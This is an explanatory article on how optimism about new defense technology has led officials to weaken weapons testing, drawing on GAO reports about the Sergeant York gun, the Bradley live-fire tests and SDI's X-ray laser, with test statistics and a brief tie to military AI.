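# How enthusiasm for new defense technology has weakened weapons testing, and what that means for military AI

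## How weapons are tested and why enthusiasm puts tests at risk

Weapons testing is the part of military procurement in which engineers and troops find out what a new weapon does, how often it fails and whether an ordinary crew can use it in combat. In the United States, research, development and testing share a budget, which was $143.7 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Federal law specifies which tests a major weapon must go through before the Pentagon buys it in large numbers. The United States publishes more of its test findings and audits than most countries, so most of the well-documented cases of weakened testing are American.

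Weapons tests tend to reveal problems late. By the time troops try a weapon, officials have promised it to Congress, a contractor has hired people to build it and a military service has made plans around it. Everyone involved may believe it will work. Testing then looks like a delay, and officials have at times shortened tests, made them easier or postponed them. This pattern goes back at least to Army vehicles of the 1980s, and the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI now raises the same concern.

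### One weapon, from contract to full-rate production

Suppose the Navy wants 200 armored patrol boats whose crews fire small guided missiles at attacking drones. This imaginary example follows the steps of a large American weapons program.

Serious spending starts at Milestone B, when a senior official called the program's "milestone decision authority" approves full development. A program manager then contracts with a shipbuilder and runs the program with money from Congress.

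Developmental testing comes first. The builder's engineers and the program office run the engines, fire missiles from a fixed rail and check the results against the specification. The program pays for the tests, and its manager sees the results before almost anyone else. The testing is meant to find faults while they are cheap to fix, so a good series of tests finds many.

Live-fire testing is required by Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces. To test the boat's survivability, testers load it with its normal fuel and explosives, then fire munitions at it that it would probably meet in combat. They look mainly at what would happen to the crew. To test the missile's lethality, they fire it at realistic targets. The program pays for these tests too, and they must happen early enough for designers to correct the flaws they reveal. The Secretary of Defense reports the results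 to the congressional defense committees. The Secretary can waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical", but must then explain how else the Pentagon will judge the boat. In war or mobilization, the President can suspend the requirement altogether.

At Milestone C, the decision authority lets the yard begin low-rate production with a limited first order of, say, 12 boats. The yard learns to build them, and the testers get boats from a production line instead of hand-finished prototypes.

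The next stage is operational testing, in which ordinary military personnel use the weapon under realistic conditions. The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force in Norfolk, Virginia, would test this boat with sailors operating it. According to HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation Capability*, the force evaluates whether new systems are effective, suitable and able to survive cyberattack before they reach the fleet. "Effective" means the boat does its job in combat, and "suitable" means sailors can keep it running, repair it and work with it day to day.

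Another section of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code protects this test from the influence of people who want the boat. The Pentagon's test office (formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E) must approve the test plan in writing, including its funding, although the boat program pays for the test. The office also decides how many boats the testers need. The shipbuilder's employees may not help conduct the test, except in jobs they would also do in wartime. A study based only on computer simulation does not count as the test.

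Afterwards the test office writes a report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the boat is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary and the congressional committees receive the same text, though the Secretary may attach comments. The public gets summaries of the year's testing in documents such as DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

By law, the Pentagon may not decide on full-rate production and buy the other 188 boats until the Navy has completed the operational test and Congress has the report. The law does not require the boat to pass, so an official can read that it is ineffective and order the rest anyway. The test can still influence the purchase because officials and Congress can read the results before the Pentagon decides.

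Pressure to move quickly can weaken testing at several points. Programs pay for tests out of their own funds, so a manager who is over budget has an incentive to cut testing. The Pentagon can also send a weapon into use before the full-rate production decision, in which case the test office reports "as soon as practicable" afterwards. Some programs use the middle tier of acquisition, a fast purchasing route for prototypes and quick fielding. Staff at the test office told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire testing requirements (GAO, 2026).

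Enthusiasm has the most room to weaken testing under concurrency, which means producing a system while its developers are still designing and testing it. A little concurrency is unavoidable, since the first 12 boats are built partly for testing. Defenders of more overlap argue that it saves years and keeps a skilled workforce together, and they are right if the design is sound. If it is unsound, the cost of fixing it depends on how many boats have already been built. If testers discover that sea spray blinds the missile's seeker when 90 boats are in the water instead of 12, the Navy has to refit all 90 or sail with the fault, and by then many people would prefer that the test had not been run.

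### Why a demonstration is not a test

Before any operational testing, the shipbuilder might well stage a demonstration in which the boat fires at five drones and hits all five while admirals and members of Congress watch from a pier. The demonstration is impressive to watch, but it rules out surprisingly little.

If each missile hits with probability p, the chance of n hits in n shots is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. To find out how bad the missile could be, one asks which value of p would make a perfect score happen only 5% of the time:

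0.05 = p^n

Five hits in five test shots show, with 95% confidence, only that a missile's true success rate is at least about 55%. A missile with a 55% success rate would still hit all five targets about one time in twenty. This figure is a lower bound, and the best estimate of the success rate is higher.

Longer perfect runs help, but slowly:

| Successes in a row, no failures | Lowest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
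|---|---|
| 5 | about 55% |
| 10 | about 74% |
| 29 | about 90% |
| 59 | about 95% |
| 299 | about 99% |

A single miss makes the requirement steeper. Showing 99% reliability with one failure in the record takes 473 shots instead of 299.

The formula assumes that every shot has the same chance of success, that no outcome affects the next, and that testers fixed the number of shots beforehand and counted all of them. A contractor who declares an awkward miss a "no-test" and fires again violates these assumptions. An engineer who changes the missile's software halfway through does too, because the early shots tested a different missile.

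Demonstrations most often fall short as tests because their conditions don't resemble actual use. On the day of the show, the water is calm, the drones fly a known path, and factory technicians have spent a week on the launcher. A success rate calculated from such trials applies only to those conditions. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, describes an experimental target-recognition algorithm that developers trained on one sensor's view of a single missile at a slant. Shown several missiles from almost directly overhead, the algorithm worked about 25% of the time, and it assigned 90% confidence to its wrong answers. No number of successful trials at the original angle would have revealed this problem.

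If a missile cost $500,000, firing 299 of them to demonstrate reliability would cost about $150 million, so nobody is going to do it. Testers learn more from fewer shots by recording how far each missile passed from its target, testing cheap components many times, and checking simulations against a handful of real firings. These methods are sensible, but each adds an assumption that somebody has to defend, which is a good reason for an outsider to approve the test plan.

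Demonstrations are useful for showing that something is possible. Tests of the Navy's rail gun, which uses electromagnetic force instead of an explosive charge, showed that it could fire projectiles at hypersonic speeds, and officials and contractors talked of a revolution in naval warfare. But these early firings did not show whether the gun would be practical on a warship. Heat wore out the barrels, the rate of fire was slow, and ships had too little electrical power to spare. Lin reports that the Navy cancelled the program in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million, with cost and the progress of rival weapons also counting against it.

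### The hype cycle and its critics

The rise and fall of a technology like the rail gun is popularly called a "hype cycle". Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner, introduced it in 1995 as a curve of expectations over time. A breakthrough attracts publicity, and expectations climb to a peak that the technology cannot justify. They drop into a "trough of disillusionment" when the technology disappoints early users, then recover more slowly as people learn what it is good for. Gartner says the process often takes three to five years and acknowledges that some innovations "fall off along the way".

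Technologies often don't follow the hype cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, found that Gartner's own technology databases did not match the model well. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity and concluded that patterns of hype vary a lot. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the "trough of disillusionment" never recover.

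Gartner also has a patchy record of placing individual technologies on its hype cycle. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of the annual charts. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* describes how well they predicted as "Not that well." The first chart, from 1995, showed speech recognition close to maturity, but it took decades more, as Mullany noted in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Some scholars regard the whole model as a folk theory, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

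The term "hype cycle" is a useful label for expectations that outrun the evidence and then collapse, but it is a poor forecast. The predicted recovery deserves particular suspicion with weapons, because a manager whose system has just failed a test can cite the curve to argue that the system will improve. Some systems do, but the curve is no evidence that a particular one will, and finding out takes another test.

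### Where the optimism comes from

Capable people keep believing too much in new defense technology too early. Lin, writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, sorts the causes into psychological, cultural and organizational ones. These harm testing in different ways.

The planning fallacy is the habit of estimating cost and time from the best case, ignoring how similar projects went. Operational tests come near the end of a schedule, so when design work overruns and the delivery date doesn't change, there is less time for testing, even if nobody opposes it.

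Motivated reasoning affects how people interpret test results. They hold evidence they dislike to a higher standard than evidence they like, so they take a hit as confirmation of the design and dismiss a miss as an anomaly caused by the weather. Lin describes a related bias, in which people judge from the information in front of them and forget what is missing. A briefing on a missile interceptor may dwell on successful demonstrations and leave out decoys that the interceptor has not yet been tested against.

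Optimists also tend to assume that the enemy won't adapt. In the early 1970s, American officials expected a long lead in missiles carrying several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. The Soviet Union soon built its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads. Even an honest test against today's threat doesn't show how a weapon will perform once the enemy adapts.

The cultural cause is the military's "can-do" ethos, the determination to finish the mission whatever the obstacles. This trait is admirable in a platoon, but in a program office it can make someone who raises a technical objection look defeatist. Lin's example is Future Combat Systems, an Army program of the early 2000s to link new vehicles, drones, sensors and precision weapons into one network. The Army spent at least $19 billion on the program before it was canceled. A RAND study that Lin quotes found a belief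 within the program that "managers needed to maintain a positive attitude" to keep people motivated, and that dwelling on problems would not help.

The organizational causes are about money. The services compete for budgets and missions, so one service's bad test result is useful to another. A program manager's first concern is that the program survive, since a cancelled program can never prove its worth. Some managers therefore deliberately make their forecasts too favorable to win approval or funds, which scholars of large projects call strategic misrepresentation. Lin points out that an outsider usually cannot tell this from sincere optimism. The distinction still matters for designing safeguards, because better information may correct an honest mistake but won't do much when a manager knows the truth and has reasons not to share it. In that case, someone outside the program has to control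 the test plan and report the results.

Lin's list of the ways enthusiasm can harm a weapons program is persuasive, but the evidence doesn't show how often enthusiasm ruins a program or which cause does the most harm. The biases come from general research on judgment, several of the illustrations are hypothetical, and Lin picked the weapons because people had made grand claims for them. Lin argues for judging AI case by case, having found successes as well as failures. One success is software that predicts part failures across more than 3,000 Air Force aircraft.

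Lin also takes seriously the risk of too much doubt. Some optimism is necessary, since nobody builds a weapon that everyone expects to fail. Doubters have also been badly wrong, and GPS is the standard example. In the 1970s many people doubted that satellite navigation would work, and in 1977 Congress's auditors criticized the program because its future users had not formally established a need for it. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, portable receivers weighed eight kilograms and were hard to use. Today nearly every American military vehicle and weapon-delivery system relies on GPS, and the armed forces worry about depending on it too much. Lin cites the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

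GPS, which is sometimes cited as a reason to be lenient with unproven technology, is a much better argument for patient funding than for skipping tests. The auditors had complained about paperwork and demand, and troops eventually answered that complaint by using the receivers in the field.

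## Sergeant York and Bradley: two Army vehicles of the 1980s

In the early 1980s, the U.S. Army was buying two new armored vehicles for a possible war with the Soviet Union in Europe. The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. The Bradley Fighting Vehicle carries infantry into battle. The Army ordered 146 Sergeant Yorks before anyone had tried the gun in a realistic battle exercise, and the Secretary of Defense canceled the program soon after that exercise. The Bradley program survived testing, but only after a long dispute over where testers had aimed their shots at the vehicle.

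### A gun against helicopters

By the 1970s a Soviet attack helicopter could hide behind a hill, rise to fire an anti-tank missile from three to five kilometers away, and drop out of sight. The Army's anti-aircraft gun, the 20-millimeter Vulcan, had a range of about 1,200 meters, and its vehicle could not keep up with the new tanks it was supposed to protect.

The Army wanted a replacement quickly. It called the project Division Air Defense, or DIVAD, and later named the gun Sergeant York. A crew of three would operate twin 40-millimeter guns, with a radar and a computer to aim them. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army planned to buy 614 Sergeant Yorks for $4.04 billion and to have the first unit ready for combat in October 1983, about six and a half years after the program began. Seven other large Army programs of the period took nearly 12 years on average.

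The Army hoped to save those five years by supervising less and testing later. Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics had 29 months to build competing prototypes under what officials called a "hands-off" approach. Army staff met each company for two days every quarter and otherwise relied on the company's own reports. Each gun had to meet 12 firm requirements, but the companies could trade away any of 43 others to cut costs, and Ford gave up night vision.

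The two prototypes would then compete in a "shootoff", a short test that combined developmental and operational testing. The winning contractor would finish designing the gun while starting to produce it, an example of concurrency. The Army would leave many ordinary tests until production had begun, including those for durability, cold-weather operation and electromagnetic interference. It also put off finding out whether its own soldiers could operate and maintain the gun.

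Army officers admitted to Congress in 1977 that the risks were higher than usual, but they had a reasonable case for accepting them. The threat was growing, and a normal schedule might have left the tanks exposed for another decade. Both companies had to build with parts that already worked. The chassis came from the M48 tank, and Ford adapted its tracking radar from the F-16 fighter. The Army fixed the production prices while the companies were still competing. Ford also gave an unusually broad warranty that required it to correct design defects at no extra cost to the Army.

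Most of the remaining risk lay in making the parts work together, and the Army underestimated how hard that would be. On a tank chassis, a fighter's radar had to pick out a hovering helicopter among trees and hills, which nobody had designed it to do.

### Ordering guns ahead of the results

The prototypes that arrived in 1980 were so immature that the Army canceled a planned 30-day demonstration, and the shootoff finished two months late. That January, GAO had recommended that the Army develop both designs further before choosing one. The Pentagon replied that durability tests would probably give similar results for both. The Army chose Ford's design in May 1981.

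Later that year the Army ran a "check test" to see whether Ford had corrected the faults found in the shootoff. Ford had not corrected all of them, but officials supported buying the first 50 guns anyway because the prototype met most of its requirements. The contract also gave the Army three yearly options to buy at a fixed price, each tied to a calendar date rather than to the gun's performance, so an official who wanted to wait for better test results had to justify losing a good price.

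In 1982 the Army's independent testers prepared to spend seven months measuring how often the Sergeant York gun broke down and how long it took to fix. Ford tried three times to show that the prototype was ready, after which the testers judged it unsuitable for testing and stopped. Defense officials said that constant testing had nearly worn out some of its parts and that it lacked features of the production model. These were fair objections to testing that prototype, but the reliability problems continued in later prototypes and production guns.

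A smaller reliability test took its place. Ford, which was selling the gun, ran the test jointly with the Army's project manager, who was responsible for keeping the gun on schedule. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) noted that Army agencies independent of the project manager normally do this work. The change worried some officials in the Secretary's office who had supported starting production.

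Congress heard little about any of this. Henry Connor (1984), a senior GAO official, described one durability and reliability test to a Senate committee. The Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. It ran short of time and fired about 3,600 rounds, and the gun's subsystems failed so often that it traveled less than 300 miles. From the data sheet it received, Congress learned only that the Army had conducted fewer test events than planned.

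The Army's own operational testers recorded the Sergeant York gun's faults. But GAO's *The Army Needs More Comprehensive Evaluations* (1984) found that they had not estimated what later repairs would cost, how many enemy aircraft the gun would fail to shoot down, or how much better it would be than the Vulcan. Officials deciding on production therefore had only a list of defects to weigh against a project manager's argument that the Army needed the gun now.

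### The tests of 1984 and 1985

Ford delivered the first production gun in March 1984, about five months late. The Pentagon's head of research and engineering told the Army not to buy a third batch until it had solid test results, so in July the Army spent five days testing three production guns at Fort Bliss, Texas. By Connor's account, the crews hit moving targets and tracked several aircraft at once, even under electronic jamming. The testers also saw problems with the guns' reliability, with jamming at longer distances, and with keeping up with M60 tanks.

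Some in the Army hesitated to call this an operational test, because it lacked trained troops, established tactics and spare parts. The results were inconclusive. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held back further production until the Army had run fuller tests.

The first of these lasted from December 1984 to May 1985 and compared the gun with its contract. The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or 87%, which sounds like a good result. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, however. The system that powered and moved the gun was supposed to run for 260 hours between failures and managed 36. The evaluators estimated that the whole weapon ran for 21 hours between failures, against a requirement of 37. If failures strike at random, the chance of getting through 24 hours without one is

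e^(−24/21) ≈ 32%

A gun that met the requirement would have had a 52% chance.

The operational test followed, from April to June 1985. Soldiers defended a ground force against simulated air attack in 51 valid trials of half an hour each. The Army had decided beforehand what success would look like: the force should lose 27 to 36% less to air attack than it lost with the Vulcan protecting it. Four groups of evaluators then studied the results, as GAO described:

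| Evaluators | What they relied on | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation center | Mainly the 1,200 or more chances to engage an aircraft | Ineffective in its mission |
| Army operational test agency | The trials, leaving out those in which the aircraft posed no threat | Met the standard for protecting troops, but failed on availability and repair time |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | The trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct |
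| The Pentagon's test office | The same data as the Army | Only marginally better than existing weapons, ineffective, and unsuitable for combat |

Each way of counting had a weakness. The experimentation center preferred to count engagements because 51 trials made a small sample, but engagements within one trial share a crew, terrain and weather, so 1,200 of them provide less information than 1,200 independent ones. The operational test agency had some reason to drop trials in which no aircraft threatened the troops, since no gun could have saved anyone in them, but this made a small sample smaller. The agency acknowledged the limits of its method, but the official Army evaluation that followed did not.

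GAO's account suggests that assessments of the Sergeant York gun became more favorable as they moved up the Army. The Pentagon disputed this, saying the experimentation center had given only an early look at incomplete data. It also noted that the Army had admitted the gun was ineffective against helicopters hovering beyond its designed range. This admission weakens the Army's case more than the argument about sample sizes, because hovering helicopters were a main reason for buying the gun.

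Nobody disputed that the gun was hard to keep running. The Army required it to be available 90% of the time, but in the test it was available 64% of the time at best. The operational test agency estimated that the figure was 33% when time spent waiting for parts and paperwork was included.

Weinberger accepted the assessment of the test office, which Congress had created two years before, and canceled the program on August 27, 1985. By then Ford had delivered 64 guns. The Army had ordered two batches at target prices totaling $788.6 million, not counting development.

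The most famous story about the Sergeant York is that its radar once mistook a latrine's exhaust fan for a target. The story came from a trade-press reporter and helped make the gun a joke. The documented reasons for canceling the gun were that helicopters could outrange it and that it spent too much time under repair.

### GAO's verdict on the fast schedule

GAO concluded that the Army's strategy had been bad for the program "on the whole", but credited the strategy with keeping costs fairly stable, mostly because of the fixed prices. The Army never reached the stage where it would have had to negotiate without them.

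The schedule, which was the reason for the whole approach, slipped by about three and a half years:

| Step | Original plan | Actual or last projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to produce | October 1980 | May 1982 |
| First production gun delivered | June 1982 | March 1984 |
| Start of contract tests on production guns | July 1982 | December 1984 |
| First unit ready for combat | October 1983 | March 1987 (projected) |

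A lack of test information caused some of this delay. The Army had so little to support its budget request that the gun lost its first year of production funding, for fiscal 1981. That cut alone delayed the production decision by 18 months. Later, the Army had to add operational tests it had hoped to skip.

GAO said it could not separate the effects of the accelerated strategy from those of the technology, and difficult weapons run into trouble on slow schedules too. Even the projected ten years would have been shorter than the 12-year average. The Army had also used a similar strategy for the Multiple Launch Rocket System, a tracked launcher for artillery rockets, and fielded it in just over six years, only four months late.

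The rocket launcher was a simpler machine, with no radar and no moving targets to hit. Its managers had also set aside time for an operational test of production launchers before full-scale production, which the original Sergeant York plan did not. The comparison supports a fast schedule when a design is mature and there is time to deal with bad test results, but not for a weapon whose designers are still trying to get the radar and guns to work together.

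The warranty was also limited to the specifications in the contract, which testers checked under controlled conditions. Ford did not have to fix a gun that met those specifications but failed to protect troops in a realistic battle.

GAO recommended that any future accelerated program include enough testing to reveal major shortcomings before initial production. The Pentagon broadly agreed but said it needed no new guidance, because suitable rules had existed all along and officials had knowingly accepted the risk. GAO replied that the Pentagon should then enforce its existing rules.

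### James Burton and the Bradley

The Bradley was already in service when its tests became controversial. The M2 infantry version carried nine soldiers, and the M3 cavalry version carried five. Both versions had aluminum armor that could not stop large anti-tank weapons, and both carried fuel and ammunition close to the people inside.

To find out what would happen to those people, James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, called for testers to fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys fully loaded for combat. The Army had done little of this for decades. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) traced the last comprehensive series of live-fire tests on armored vehicles to Canada in the late 1950s. Since then, analysts had relied on computer models built largely on the Canadian data. The models related the damage to a vehicle to the size of the hole a warhead left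 in its armor. A later analysis found very little trend in the data when it excluded the largest warheads.

In 1984 the Pentagon started the Joint Live Fire program to fire Soviet weapons at American vehicles and aircraft already in service. The Army soon took the Bradley out of the program, saying it could test the vehicle sooner and on a larger scale by itself. The Secretary of Defense's office kept oversight. The Army gave the work to its Ballistic Research Laboratory, whose staff also developed the computer models.

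The laboratory and Burton's office wanted different things from the tests. The laboratory's testers wanted shots that would settle uncertainties in their models, while the Pentagon's manager of the joint program wanted to find the causes of casualties so that designers could remove them. Both aims were reasonable, but they led to different choices about what to load, what to fire and where to aim.

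Fuel and ammunition made the most visible difference. In a separate 1985 exercise, testers fired at an old M48 tank with water in its fuel tanks and dummy ammunition aboard, and learned in detail how fragments spread behind the armor. They also fired three shots at the hulk of another tank, this one loaded with real fuel and ammunition, and each shot caused an explosion or an uncontrolled fire. GAO warned that the two targets differed too much for a fair comparison. Still, the exercise showed that testing a loaded vehicle involves a trade-off, because it may show that everyone aboard would die but destroy much of the evidence of how they would die.

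The dispute over the ten Bradley shots of 1985, known as Phase I, was about where they were aimed. The vehicles were loaded with fuel and ammunition, but the testers directed all ten shots away from the stored ammunition. They reasoned that they already knew what a hit there would do and that a destroyed Bradley could teach them nothing more. This approach makes sense for improving a model, but it is a poor way to find out how dangerous the vehicle is because it leaves out the hits most likely to kill the whole crew. The Army also tested only the M3, although the M2 carried more soldiers.

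The testers used "overmatching" weapons, which were so powerful that they were almost certain to pierce the Bradley's armor. The Army worried that such tests would make any light vehicle look terrible, so it fired ten matching shots at a comparable foreign vehicle, which GAO's unclassified report does not name.

This comparison was also flawed, because the testers lacked the foreign vehicle's ammunition and loaded it with American ammunition that generally contained more explosive. They thought this could have strongly affected only one of the ten shots, and they noted the problem in a draft report. Congress received a different report, which did not mention the substitution and said that the foreign vehicle had carried its full combat load and that the Bradley was less vulnerable.

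### What GAO found and what the Army replied

The quarrel reached Congress on January 28, 1986, when Burton and General Maxwell Thurman, the Army's vice chief of staff, appeared before a House subcommittee, according to a hearing summary reposted as *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023).

Two weeks later GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) concluded that Phase I had not realistically shown the M3's vulnerability or likely casualties. The Army had collected too little information and used only part of it in its report, which left out expected casualties and the likelihood of losing the whole vehicle. GAO also found that the Army had set test conditions that made the Bradley look less vulnerable. The official who monitored the tests had reported that most anti-tank weapons did considerable damage, and that the Army avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas.

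In its 1987 review, GAO noted that earlier investigators had not concluded that the testers chose their shots to make the Bradley look good. GAO's broader point was that anyone who picks shots by judgment can unintentionally bias the test, and can't easily prove afterwards that the choices were unbiased.

The Army's main reply was that surviving a hit is only part of surviving a battle. GAO set out the relationship as a product of three probabilities:

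P(kill) = P(engaged) × P(hit, if engaged) × P(kill, if hit)

If an enemy engages the vehicle 40% of the time, hits it in 70% of those engagements and destroys it with half of the hits, the chance of a kill is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 14%. Live-fire tests measure only the chance that a hit destroys the vehicle. The Army argued that the Bradley's speed, firepower and tactics would keep the chances of being engaged and hit low.

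The argument is sound as far as it goes, and live-fire results alone could never show that the Bradley was a bad vehicle. But the argument relied on numbers that the Army had not yet measured. In November a follow-up report with the same main title, GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986), called the Bradley's ability to carry infantry safely "questionable", because the Army had not demonstrated how well the vehicle could use cover and concealment.

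### Choosing where to aim

The Army began a second phase of live-fire tests in March 1986 and suspended it in April, after the Secretary's office objected to how the Army chose aim points. Under the Army's proposal, testers would lay an ellipse over the middle of the vehicle as a gunner would see it, and the test director would pick impact points inside the ellipse. Gunners learn to aim at the middle, and the Army calculated that the ellipse would contain 68% of hits.

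That figure is correct for shots that scatter along a single line. Shots at a vehicle scatter both sideways and up and down. If the scatter follows a bell curve in each direction, the share that lands within k standard deviations of the center is

1 − e^(−k²/2)

The Army's ellipse extended one standard deviation, so k is 1 and the share is 39%. The Pentagon's program manager pointed out the mistake and added that only 29% of combat hits from the RPG-7, a common rocket-propelled grenade, had landed within such an ellipse. In combat, vehicles move, hills hide parts of them, and frightened gunners shoot through smoke. Aiming at the middle would therefore have produced more hits there, and fewer elsewhere, than a real battle does.

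Critics of the Army wanted to choose test shots at random from records of combat hits. Random selection protects against bias, including unintended bias. But it can be wasteful, because several shots may land in nearly the same place and each can ruin an expensive vehicle. Statisticians at Los Alamos National Laboratory reviewed the dispute and concluded that the two sides had different objectives.

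A National Research Council committee worked out a compromise, which the Army adopted. Testers would choose the angle of attack and the point of impact at random, discard near-duplicates, and make every shot pass through the crew compartment. If a shot would clearly destroy the vehicle, they could record it as a kill without firing. GAO approved of the protection against bias but noted that the method would miss casualties caused by damage outside the crew compartment.

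Testing resumed in October 1986 under a six-volume plan, the most thorough that GAO had seen for any live-fire test. The plan focused on casualties and covered both versions of the Bradley, but it relied on very few shots. To compare the standard M3 with an improved one, the Army planned 12 matched pairs of shots and would count how often each vehicle did better. For the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, the improved vehicle would have to do better in at least 10 of the 12 pairs. If it were truly better in 70% of such pairs, it would meet that standard only about a quarter of the time.

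GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) also found that the tests included too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons to produce statistically significant results. The Army intended to fill the gaps with computer models, although the dispute had begun over weaknesses in such models.

### The changes to the vehicle and the law

By December 1987, test results had led the Army to decide to restow the Bradley's ammunition internally, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987).

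Larger claims about the changes come from people who took sides. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, wrote in *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) that Burton's tests forced the Army to improve the armor and fire protection and saved American lives. It was answering a critic who thought the 1991 Gulf War had proved the reformers wrong. Both claims are hard to check because the Bradleys that fought in 1991 had already been through years of testing and modification, so their record can't show how the original design would have done.

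Burton told his side in a memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*, which later became a film. The National Security Journal describes the book as a detailed account of how careerism and incompetence undermined weapons tests. A memoir can be valuable on what a participant saw and heard, but Burton was a party to the dispute, and the film is a comedy. GAO separately documented the shots aimed away from the ammunition, the untested infantry version and the omissions in the report to Congress. The accusation that officers deliberately rigged the tests goes further than GAO's findings.

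Congress wrote the main lessons into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1987. Charles Bennett, who chaired the House subcommittee on seapower and strategic materials, had introduced a bill in 1986 to require live-fire tests before production. The act was slightly less strict. It allowed a major new vehicle or aircraft to enter low-rate production, but not to go beyond it until the Pentagon had finished realistic survivability tests. The same rule applied to major munitions and missiles, which needed lethality tests.

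The law's requirements for realistic enemy weapons, a full load of fuel and explosives, and a focus on casualties all address points raised in the Bradley dispute. A separate section ordered more tests of the Bradley, comparing the Army's "high survivability" version with a "minimum casualty" version that the Secretary's office had encouraged.

The law allowed waivers for cost and for war from the start. The cost waiver addresses a real difficulty, since a good test may destroy the weapon. But GAO found that live-fire tests cost a very small percentage of total program costs, so expense is a weak reason to waive them for most weapons. At the time, it mattered more that the general requirement did not apply to weapons already in service and did not specify who should choose the aim points.

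The Sergeant York's managers postponed their hardest tests, as anyone could see by comparing the test dates with the order dates. The Bradley's testers fired live weapons at loaded vehicles, but critics accused them of choosing shots the vehicles were likely to survive. Only someone who knew where the ammunition was stored and had access to the shot diagrams could check that accusation.

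## Missile defense from the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

Investigators could check parts of the Bradley dispute against shot diagrams and damaged vehicles. Claims about defense against long-range nuclear missiles are much harder to check. Nobody can stage a nuclear attack to test a defense, a single interceptor test can cost more than $200 million, and governments keep much of the data secret.

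Missile defense is also unusually difficult. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for a few minutes and then releases its warhead in space, perhaps with decoys. The warhead coasts for around 20 minutes before it falls toward its target at several kilometers per second. The defender has to find the warhead, tell it apart from everything else nearby and destroy it, with little time for a second try.

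American officials were confident in missile defense long before they had reason to be. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* quotes an Army research director who told Congress in 1961 that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a nuclear-armed interceptor. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said of its successor that "all major engineering problems have been solved". The Army opened one site, in North Dakota, in 1975, but it closed within months because it was too expensive and probably could not have stopped a large attack.

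### The X-ray laser

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied weapons based on the ground and in orbit. Its most exotic idea was the X-ray laser, in which a nuclear bomb would explode in space and drive beams of X-rays at enemy missiles in the instant before the blast destroyed the device.

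Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California tested the principle of the X-ray laser in underground nuclear explosions. In December 1983 Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped found the laboratory, wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that Livermore had demonstrated such a laser. Teller said that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the project was ready for engineering.

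Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's nuclear design work, thought this premature. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) describes a correction that Woodruff drafted six days later. He changed "quantitative" to "qualitative", meaning that the results matched the predictions less closely and that the physicists understood the laser less well. He also wrote that critical experiments were needed before anyone could judge whether a weapon was feasible. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send it, reasoning that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

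A year later Teller made a much larger claim. He told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that one Super-Excalibur module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles rose into its field of view. Super-Excalibur was a newer idea than Excalibur, Livermore's original design, and its beam was meant to be far brighter than the goal set for Excalibur's. It existed mainly on paper, and no nuclear test of the concept had taken place.

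Woodruff drafted another letter, in which he wrote that at current funding Livermore would not reach even Excalibur's brightness in the twentieth century. He estimated that about $150 million a year for several years might make that possible, but a complete weapon would take more years and several billion dollars. He called the desk-sized weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel objected to the request for money, which should have gone through the Department of Energy, and again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter.

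Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours but left nothing in writing. He never got to make his case to the national security adviser or the director of the CIA, who had also heard the optimistic version. He resigned his post in October 1985. The following year, a congressman asked Batzel whether any quantitative data supported the desk-sized weapon. Batzel said none did, though he later told GAO that no data refuted it either.

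GAO found that others at the laboratory besides Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood made optimistic statements. Woodruff, the manager who objected to their claims, himself wrote in a January 1984 memorandum that two of Teller's three factors were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Soon after Teller's letters, Woodruff and other managers also began to mention Super-Excalibur's brightness goal in their presentations. Most of the statements Woodruff had called too optimistic resembled the laboratory's official ones, GAO found, and the Livermore scientists it interviewed disagreed about whether the statements he criticized were accurate.

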